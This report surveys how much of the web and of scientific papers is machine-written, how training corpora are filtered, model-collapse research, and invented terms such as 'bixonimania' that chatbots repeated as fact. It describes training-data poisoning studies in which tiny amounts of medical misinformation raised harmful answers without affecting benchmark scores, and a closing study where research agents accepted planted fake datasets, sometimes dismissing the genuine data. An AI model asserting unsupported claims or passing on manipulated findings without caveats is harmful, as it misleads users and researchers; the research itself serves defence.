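Suppose a detector flags 4.5% of human-written pages and 72% of machine-written ones. If it flags 25% of a batch, then about 30% of the batch is machine-written, since (25 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5) ≈ 0.30.

Visokay and colleagues extended this correction by letting the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of these older pages when they were in English and 28.5% when they mixed English with another language. It caught only 36% of the machine-written test texts in languages other than English.

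The 95% interval for the final figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. The researchers added a second detector for English, but by their own estimates it did hardly better than chance on web pages, so the result depends mainly on Open Pangram. That detector's success rate on English also ranged from 66% to 100% across test sets.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages from July 2026, compared with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33% a month later for pages entirely in English. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but correcting for a detection rate of 72% would raise its figure only to about 13%. Pew also used a stricter setting, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and probably missed more machine-written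 ones. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar clutter, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share for English is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, although both studies show it rising steadily since 2022.

Machine-written text is more common among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages as the Internet Archive first saved them. The share they classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted had reached about 35% by mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that about half of new English articles are mainly machine-written, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

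| What the researchers counted | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 | 4.5% (English pages) | about 28% (English test texts) | 24%, after correction |
| English pages, July 2026 | about 1% | not measured | 10% |
| New English pages, first half of 2025 | none in small tests | none in small tests | 35% |
| New English articles, early 2026 | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% | 50% |

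Graphite is a marketing firm, and its low rate of missed text comes from an easy test, in which the detectors had to recognise unedited articles that three models had written from summaries. Graphite also counted only dated pages labelled as articles, which commercial publishers probably produce more of than hobbyists or town councils do.

Most of the growth in machine-written pages is in obscure parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are, then divided them into six groups. The share of machine-written pages was 12% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central, and the two least central groups accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021. On government and university sites, about 6% of pages were machine-written.

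Machine-written text isn't necessarily false. Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from their sample and found no significant rise in errors as AI text became more common. But they counted a claim as an error only if the checkers found reliable evidence against it. Checkers would have marked a falsehood in a data void as "not enough evidence", so the study could easily have missed the kind of error most likely to spread through the loop.

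### Wikipedia and scientific papers

Machine-written text makes up a much smaller share of Wikipedia than of the web, at least by older measurements. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) applied two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to articles created in August 2024. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before March 2022, when almost any flag would be a false alarm. The detectors then flagged over 5% of new English articles and fewer in German, French and Italian. Subtracting the false alarms leaves at least 4% for English. The true share could be considerably higher, because the researchers could not measure how many machine-written articles the detectors missed. The share among all Wikipedia articles is lower, since most are old. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates an LLM impact of about 1% in certain categories.

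Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 were flagged by the AI-text detector Pangram. When staff checked the flagged articles by hand, more than two-thirds contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that did not support it. Such a sentence may still be true, but if it is false, the citation makes it more convincing to readers and harder for editors to spot.

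Traces of AI are now normal in biomedical papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied about 1.2 million papers from the open archive PubMed Central. They looked for these traces without a detector, by tracking 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became more common in papers after ChatGPT's release.

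For each word, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would use it without AI. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. If *q* is the observed share, *h* the predicted share and β the share of papers with AI help, then:

β ≥ (*q* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*)

For "these", this gives at least 25% (17 ÷ 67). This is a minimum because the formula assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word, and many don't. The researchers therefore looked for papers containing at least one word from a large set of such words, as nearly every AI-assisted paper would. By this method, 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025, with a standard error of three percentage points. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the correct answer.

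The simulations can't test the assumption that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. Scientists who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, and the method would count their papers as AI-assisted. The result does fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Other fields may differ. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates 27% for abstracts in 2025, though with a different word-frequency method.

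The 89% figure counts whole papers, and a single edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to be counted. Among random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods. Much of this is polishing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites a finding that in 80% of the papers acknowledging ChatGPT, it had been used for editing and proofreading. A model that improves a researcher's English adds words to the corpus but usually no new claims. Such a paper matters far less for the repetition loop than a web page that a model wrote from scratch.

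### From the web to the corpus

Even if 24% of pages are partly machine-written, the share of training text may be different. The crawler first has to find and save a page, and it can't reach text behind logins or on sites that block it, which excludes much of social media. A corpus that combines snapshots from many years also contains more old human text than the latest snapshot does.

Developers then discard much of what they collect. *AICC* (2025), which describes a large web corpus, lists a typical sequence: removing exact copies, sorting by language, applying quality rules, blocking certain addresses and keywords, and removing near-copies. The last step compares short runs of words and drops pages that share too many of them.

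Removing copies is a good defence against a falsehood that many sites have pasted word for word, but it does little against one that language models have reworded. Machine-written text can be highly varied. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports only 1,729 near-copies among the 159.6 million documents it had machines write for training.

Quality filters are no better at recognising falsehoods. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), many score a page by its resemblance to sources that the developers consider good, while others use a language model's rating. Neither method checks facts. Fluent machine-written text may even have an advantage, since one filter tested in the DataComp-LM project was trained on examples of good text that came partly from OpenHermes, a collection of mostly language-model output. Filters also vary in strictness. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an openly licensed corpus,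 uses a filter of this type with a very low threshold that removes only the noisiest pages.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how many pages survived filtering after researchers inserted comments into them. Rule-based filters let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest. That left 5.5% of the original pages, and removing duplicates did not change the figure. An English page is more likely to survive because the language filter is unlikely to reject it. If English pages pass the first filter as often as others, about one in seven would survive (28.8% × 47.1%).

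The imaginary knuckle-myth example assumed that half of new pages reach the next corpus. If only one in seven did, its loop gain would fall from 0.2 to just under 0.06. The one-in-seven rate comes from one set of filters and one type of page, so the rate for newsletters or health sites could be quite different.

Finally, developers don't give all the remaining text equal weight. If Wikipedia makes up 1% of a corpus and the model reads it five times, it accounts for nearly 5% of training. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of building an open model, recommends considering such weighting, partly because repeated copies of a page can be a sign of quality. Favouring well-linked sites would reduce the share of machine-written text, which is less common there, while adding synthetic collections like QVAC Genesis III would increase that share. Without the companies' own figures, we can't tell whether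 the share in a current corpus is above or below 24%.

### How little false text is enough

In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing far less than 1% of a training corpus with machine-written medical misinformation made harmful answers more common in language models trained on it. The models still did about as well as uncorrupted ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

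Benchmarks miss such errors because they test a limited number of well-established facts, which the rest of the corpus still states correctly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* found the same weakness by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights, a method it tested on 1,025 false biomedical facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The experiment used no false training text, so it can't show how many pages an attacker would need, but it confirms that a model can score well and still get specific facts wrong.

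Alber and colleagues caught most of the harmful answers by comparing them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. Because this method checks a model's answers, nobody has to find the false pages in the corpus. But it needs a good database, and no comparable one exists for gossip, folk history or last week's news.

A falsehood's share of the whole corpus, tiny in this experiment, is a poor measure of its influence, because what a model learns about a subject depends mainly on the text about that subject. Suppose a corpus of a billion pages includes 10,000 about knuckle-cracking, most of them dismissing the myth, and none about an invented side effect of an obscure drug. A hundred false pages on either subject would be 0.00001% of the corpus, but they would make up about 1% of the text about knuckle-cracking and all of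 the text about the side effect. Even if the corpus had plenty of accurate articles about the drug, none would mention the side effect to deny it.

The poisoning experiment therefore tells us more about data voids than about popular myths like the one about knuckle cracking. Accidental errors are also uncoordinated, unlike an attack. A chatbot's mistake would have to appear on many pages to have a similar effect. This is most likely when many people ask the same question and publish the same wrong answer.

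### Watermarks, credentials and detectors

Developers could look for watermarks to keep machine-written text out of a corpus. A watermarking program uses a secret key to make a model slightly favour certain words over equally suitable ones. Anyone with the key can later test whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would produce. Google tried this on Gemini, and across about 20 million responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary text as equally good. But rewording removes the pattern, short texts contain too few words to test, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

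Content credentials record where genuine material came from. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. Dolezal and colleagues favour such proof of human origin over trying to detect machine text afterwards, because they consider watermarks easy to evade and expect that detectors may become less reliable. But anyone can copy a paragraph of text without its record. Nearly everything already on the web also has no such record, so a developer who required credentials today would have very little to train on.

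Detectors work without cooperation from whoever produced the text, but their errors would be damaging at this scale. With Visokay and colleagues' settings, Open Pangram would throw out more than a quarter of the human pages that mix English with another language, and keep nearly two-thirds of the machine-written pages in languages other than English. A stricter setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely flagged pre-ChatGPT essays as AI-written, but its false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and counted "mixed" ones. People can also evade detection easily. The two detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) missed about 96% or more of the machine-written text that a rewriting tool had altered.

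Filtering out machine-written text, even with a perfect detector, would be a crude way to remove falsehoods. It would also remove accurate machine-written pages, including those that correct a myth, and keep every human-written page that repeats one.

### Older text, Wikipedia's rules and the AI Act

Developers could instead train only on text from before 2023. This would exclude nearly all language-model output. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two as machine-written. But old text also contains falsehoods, and GPT-3 learned the knuckle myth from it. A model trained only on old text would also not know about recent events or corrections. It would have to look them up, and retrieval would bring back the new pages that the developers had tried to avoid.

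Wikipedia's editors try to stop machine-written text before it reaches any corpus. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the English edition banned adding chatbot text in March 2026, with exceptions for minor copyediting and AI-assisted translation. According to TechYes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026), the policy requires evidence beyond writing style before anyone restricts an editor, because some people naturally write like a language model.

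The exception for translation is a risk, as 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes. After faulty translations from one organisation, editors agreed to block any of its translators who made another error after four warnings in six months. Rules also differ between language editions, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), and the smallest editions depend heavily on machine translation but have few people to enforce any rules.

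Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide text, image, audio or video generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave older systems until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions a voluntary code of practice on how to mark content.

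If companies comply, developers will recognise unaltered chatbot text more easily. But the duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which covers much of what scientists use AI for. It also doesn't require developers to look for the marks or leave marked text out of a corpus. A user who rewrites an answer can accidentally remove a mark in the text itself, as with any other watermark.

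### Human text that repeats a model

None of these measures can single out the text at the centre of the repetition loop. Someone who believes a chatbot's answer about knuckles and later repeats it in a newsletter has written human text. A detector that classifies it as human is correct, and a content credential would accurately record it as human-written. It carries no watermark, because the writer chose the words. Neither Wikipedia's ban nor Article 50 applies. A cut-off date would exclude the newsletter, but also everything else people have written since.

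The measurements above all count machine-written wording, so they include a scientist's own findings written up by a model but miss a model's error repeated in a person's own words. No study has yet measured how many human-written pages contain a claim that came from a chatbot. That would be hard to measure because people often forget where they learned something.

Checking claims against their sources works better because it doesn't matter who wrote the sentence. When Pangram flags a student's text, Wiki Education asks the student to quote the passage that supports each claim, and won't let the text go live if the student can't. This would catch an invented citation, but not a source that had picked up the claim from a chatbot, much as the *Telegraph* picked up the "Brazilian aardvark". It is also very slow, since about half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking the 178 flagged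 articles, whereas an average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyse.

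## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models

Developers can't reliably keep machine-written text out of training data, so they will train new models partly on the output of old ones. If most of the data is machine-written, each generation of models can lose some of the variety and accuracy of the one before, which researchers call model collapse. The effect on popular falsehoods isn't obvious, because a model that loses variety could lose either a myth or its correction.

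### Nine rounds of copying

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. To make an artificial dataset as large as the original, they divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on that dataset alone, had it write another, and continued to generation 9, counting the model trained on the real articles as generation 0.

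One prompt was about who built medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued it with a muddled passage about Revival churches. Generation 1 mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each word when it predicts real text, so lower is better. Perplexity rose when the models were trained only on machine output. When they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each new dataset, performance fell only slightly.

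Rare content should disappear first, because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts, and a model writes 10,000 new texts in which each fact is as likely to appear as before. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions this fact, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. A fact that appears in one of every hundred texts is almost certain to survive. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original text.

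The Wikipedia experiment supports this order only indirectly, because the researchers did not track individual facts. They used the original model to score how probable its successors' text was. Later models generated more and more passages that the original scored as very likely, which fits a loss of rare material. But they also generated some that the original would never have produced, so new errors were appearing at the same time.

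Two features of the design made collapse more likely. The models generated text by beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most probable, so they favoured common wording from the start. In the main version, the researchers threw away all the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old text. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one condition the new collection replaced the previous one, and in the other the researchers added it to all the earlier text.

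The table gives each model's loss on stories it had not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it writes. At 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned, and at 0.3 it strongly favours the most likely words.

| Model and temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, text added | Generation 4, text replaced | Generation 10, text replaced |
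|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

When the researchers kept the old text, the models even improved a little. The larger amount of training text does not fully explain this. In another test, the researchers replaced the old text with enough new machine-generated text to match the size of the growing collection, and the small GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation.

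A simplified mathematical version shows why keeping the old text helps. Instead of language models, it uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the error of the first model, the error after *n* generations is:

- replacing the data: *n* × *E*
- adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size if each dataset replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, and because the error is squared, its noise adds only a hundredth of the original error.

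GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The comparison is still valid, because keeping the old text helps later models stay close to the starting collection, whoever wrote it and whether or not it is true. If many of the stories had warned children against cracking their knuckles, keeping them would have preserved that warning too.

Keeping old data may also fail to protect rare details. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with an image model trained on photographs of faces. Error still grew when they kept the old pictures, though much more slowly than when they did not. The generated faces continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

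### What a 1% share can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They reported that collapse can occur even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it. Their main result also comes from linear regression. When there is plenty of data, the error is approximately:

error ≈ *σ*² × *d*/*n* + *p*² × *c*²

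Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and *σ*² is the amount of random noise. *p* is the synthetic share of the data, and *c*² measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data differs from the true one. The first term shrinks towards zero as the developer collects more data, but the second doesn't, so it sets a floor on the error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

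When 1% of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001 × *c*², one ten-thousandth of its height when all the data is synthetic. At 10%, it is one hundredth. A small share of flawed data can therefore eventually stop a model from improving, but the result does not show that it will ruin the model. Later papers often leave out this distinction. For example, *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) mentions in its introduction that as little as 1% synthetic data has been shown to cause collapse, but not how small the effect would be.

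Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic versions of them. When a moderate share of the text was synthetic, the models improved more slowly as training text was added. The researchers expected progress to stop eventually but did not observe this in the language experiment.

The formula is still useful for thinking about falsehoods, because more text averages out random mistakes but can't remove an error that all the synthetic text shares. A large corpus will outweigh chatbots' unrelated mistakes about knuckle cracking, but collecting more of their answers won't help if they all repeat the myth that it causes arthritis. The researchers also tried giving synthetic data less weight. With enough real data, the best weight was close to zero, so the remedy amounts to discarding the synthetic data, which the developer would first have to identify.

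### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another didn't because it had stopped rising.

The two regression results are compatible for a similar reason. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing it. A model's error can stay below a fixed limit over many generations and still be higher than it would have been with clean data.

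Even the Wikipedia experiment seems to show a real but limited loss of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that, in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model. They still count the appearance of text that the original model would never have written as collapse under one of the eight definitions.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure, because developers keep human text and are getting better at filtering. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the experiment that kept the old text, so this assessment is not neutral. But its main criticism of the early studies is sound, because they assumed that old text is discarded after a model is trained, when in practice it remains available.

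Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic. They write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. Collapse is irreversible in a closed loop, where nothing can bring back a lost fact, but a developer who has kept an old corpus can train a new model on it. Xie and Hu agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that rare material is at risk, and they list worse performance on rare subjects among the early signs of collapse.

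Researchers also disagree about how quickly models collapse. In a simple model of repeated copying, the number of generations before only one possible output remains is proportional to the amount of data times its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing this total collapse. But quality can suffer much sooner. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 32,768 real pictures and repeatedly trained an image model on its own output. After several rounds, the model could only copy the pictures it had learned from.

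Recent theory has focused on what keeps models stable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies the type of model behind many image generators. If a fraction *α* of each new dataset is fresh real data, and each generation's errors are small, an error made *m* generations ago keeps only (1 − *α*)²ᵐ of its original weight. An error from five generations ago keeps about 0.1% of its weight when half the data is fresh, and 35% when a tenth is fresh.

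Whether a model collapses depends on the source of its synthetic text as well as the amount. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. Damage spreads to a model when it learns from an unstable source, either directly or through other models.

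On the real web, model-written text comes from many different models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then pooled and redistributed their output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, but four models did best on average over the ten rounds. The researchers' explanation is that different models can correct each other's errors. Such correction would help less with popular falsehoods, because chatbots trained on much the same web pages are likely to share the same myths.

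### Losing facts while the average improves

Most of these studies measure perplexity or a similar average. A model can score well on such measures, as on the medical benchmarks in the poisoning experiment, and still get specific facts wrong.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the factual knowledge of two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, which they trained through six stages. At every stage after the first, the latest model rewrote the entire previous dataset, and the researchers added new human text. By the last stage, only about 15% of the dataset was new human text. The researchers wrote five questions for each paragraph of the original text. Each question offered a true and a false continuation, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers then checked which continuation the model gave a higher probability.

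When the human text came from Wikipedia, Llama's overall score rose from 64.0% to 69.2%, probably because each stage added new human text. But on the first batch, which the models had rewritten at every stage, accuracy dropped below 75% between the first and second generations. The researchers had set 75% as the point of failure because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A developer who saw only the overall score would miss this decline. Llama's scores on separate tests of grammar and common sense also fell by about 12 percentage points each.

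The researchers then changed the training so that the model ignored any word it already predicted with more than 90% confidence. Models tend to be unusually confident about their own text, so this reduces the influence of machine-written passages without anyone identifying them. On the first batch, accuracy reached the failure point after about three generations. The change could delay the loss of rare facts, but it can't separate true rare claims from false ones.

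The models in the experiment rewrote every old page, which is harsher than reality because most pages on the web stay as they are. The experiment also tested whether models retained information from their training text, not whether they became more likely to repeat popular myths instead of the truth. But the difference between the two scores is a good reason to test facts separately, including those that few pages mention.

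### How sampling favours the more common claim

The way a model chooses its words can remove rare facts, and it can also change the balance between two common claims that contradict each other, an effect that can be called sharpening. At a temperature below 1, the model picks likely words more often than the probabilities it learned in training, so a claim with a small majority in the training text gets a larger majority in the output. The next model learns the larger majority and increases it again in its own output.

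The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 60% of the texts on a subject make one claim and 40% make the opposite claim. Each model learns these shares perfectly and writes at a temperature of 0.7. The odds of the majority claim are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Sampling at this temperature raises the odds to the power of 1/0.7, which is the same as multiplying their logarithm by 1/0.7:

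1.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 1.78, which is a share of 64%

If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, the share rises to 70%, then 77%, 84% and, in the fifth generation, 92%. The opposite claim falls from 40% to 8%. The table compares this with other ways of building each new corpus.

| What each new corpus contains | Claim that starts at 60% | Claim that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 92% after five generations | 8% after five generations |
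| All earlier text, plus an equal batch from each new model | 67% after five generations | 33% after five generations |
| Half model output, half fresh human text that stays at 60% | settles near 66% | settles near 34% |
| Nine-tenths model output, one-tenth fresh human text | settles near 94% | settles near 6% |

Keeping the old text greatly slows sharpening but doesn't stop it. In the second row, the majority claim would still pass 90%, though only after more than a hundred generations. Adding fresh human text does stop sharpening, and the majority claim's share settles at a level that depends on how much is added. The answers users see are also more one-sided than the corpus, with the model making the majority claim in about 72% of its output when the corpus settles at 66%.

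In the TinyStories experiment, repeatedly replacing the old text with model output did far more damage at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the researchers kept the old text, temperature made almost no difference over four generations.

Sharpening differs from the random losses in the experiments on collapse. At a temperature of 1, a claim's share drifts by chance, with no tendency to rise or fall. By the mathematics of Shumailov and colleagues, one claim eventually takes over, and each claim's chance of doing so equals its original share. The claim that starts at 40% therefore has a 40% chance of taking over. Because the outcome varies between sequences of models, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single sequence, as developers will not train hundreds and average the results. Chance matters most in data voids, where there are few texts. Ten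 texts would drift to a single claim about a hundred thousand times faster than a million would, whereas sharpening works equally fast on both.

Sharpening makes the majority claim more dominant, whether or not it is true. If most texts about knuckle-cracking call the arthritis story a myth, the correction becomes more dominant, but so does a false rumour if the first pages about a new event mostly repeat it. Training on model output therefore need not, by itself, turn a well-debunked myth back into a common belief, but it could entrench a falsehood that most texts already repeat.

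A falsehood might even spread from a minority of texts to a majority, because sampling at a low temperature favors the most common wording, which may not express the most common claim. Suppose that 40% of texts state a myth in one stock phrase, while the other 60% give the correction in two different wordings, with 30% each. The stock phrase is the most common single wording, so after five generations at a temperature of 0.7, with each model trained only on the previous one's output, the myth would rise to 73%. Real sentences vary far more, but a catchy myth may well have a more fixed wording than its correction.

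Post-training can override the balance of true and false claims in the training text, but this is easier for myths that somebody has already identified. For obscure claims, that balance is likely to matter more.

Fresh human text also gives less protection when people copy the models. In the third row of the table, the majority claim's share of the human half of the corpus stays at 60% whatever the chatbots write. If half of that human text instead repeated the claims in the chatbots' latest answers, only a quarter of the corpus would be independent of the models, and the majority claim would settle near 83% instead of 66%.

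## Two invented terms that passed through chatbots and scientific papers

"Bixonimania" is a skin disease that a Swedish researcher made up, and "vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonexistent laboratory technique whose name came from a few errors. Both terms have appeared in the output of language models and in scientific journals. Like the Eaton-Rosen name, both were distinctive enough for investigators to trace from page to page.

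### A disease with a fictional sponsor

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that she had the web archive Common Crawl in mind. She also invented a researcher and a university, because she expected models to give academic sources more weight, and mentioned the disease in blogs.

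Bixonimania supposedly gives people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much time in front of a screen. It first appeared in mid-March 2024, in a post on the blogging site Medium titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" A second Medium post followed, and then two preprints (papers put online before peer review), which Preprints.org posted on 26 April and 6 May.

Osmanovic Thunström's team filled both preprints with warning signs. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reports that a computer program recognised the disease with 92% accuracy, and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy and mention her lab on the USS Enterprise, and it lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The second preprint,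 *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and gives results for skin types Q and Z, although the actual scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red.

Nearly all the jokes are in the body. The first preprint's abstract has none and gives the disease's frequency as about one person in 90,000. Search tools often pass a model only short extracts from a page, so a chatbot could have received the abstract without the sentence that reveals the hoax. Even so, a careful answer would have mentioned that the only evidence was an unreviewed preprint.

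### What the chatbots answered

Two years later, Chris Stokel-Walker's *Nature* report *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (7 April 2026) made the chatbots' answers widely known. The earliest answer with an exact date came from Microsoft's Copilot. According to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" on 13 April 2024.

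Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists two more answers from that month, both taken from *Nature*. Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light exposure caused the condition, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Perplexity also treated the disease as real.

Some of these answers were to direct questions about bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A direct question implies that the disease exists, so a chatbot may accept that premise. It is more worrying when a chatbot brings up the disease with someone who has never heard of it.

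In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, it took some effort to get the chatbot to mention bixonimania. When she described pink eyelids, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A patient who stopped at the first few suggestions would not have seen the invented disease. The published answers are good evidence that chatbots could be fooled, but they don't show how many people read about the disease this way.

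### Retrieval or training

The dates suggest that the first answers came from retrieval, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data. When Copilot answered on 13 April, the first Medium post was about four weeks old, too recent to have reached a chatbot through training. But Copilot could search the web through Bing, and it probably found the blog posts that way.

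If the date is right, the preprints can't have caused Copilot's answer, because the first one went online 13 days later. Much of the press coverage makes this easy to miss. KevinMD, for instance, describes the March blog post as a paper. If Copilot relied on that anonymous post, it took even less to mislead it than an academic-looking paper full of jokes.

The other answers from April 2024 are harder to explain. They are unlikely to have come from training, because the models available that month had almost certainly learned from text older than the word "bixonimania". The models may have retrieved a page about the disease, or they may have generated a plausible reply from the user's question without any information about it. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests that it had found a page, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

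By 2026 the preprints were nearly two years old, so newer models could have learned about the disease in training as well. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told *Nature* that March that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but treated the disease as real a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

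Companies don't usually retrain a model within a few days, so the change probably had another cause, such as different search results, different wording or the randomness in how models choose words. Asking each model many times with and without web search could have settled the question, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

More recent systems still accept planted scientific material that they find by searching. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested three AI research agents, programs that find data, analyse it and write up the result by themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers altered real datasets on five topics, including the safety of self-driving cars and discrimination in hiring, to support a false conclusion, and placed them among the agents' genuine search results. They kept the fakes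 in private storage that looked public to the agents, so that no one else would be misled.

In half of the 450 runs, the agent's report presented the false finding without a caveat. The agents noticed the manipulation in 6% of runs. The fakes' success rate ranged from 31% with GPT-5.5 to 62% with Gemini. Sometimes an agent found both versions of a dataset, criticised the real one's methods and accepted the fake.

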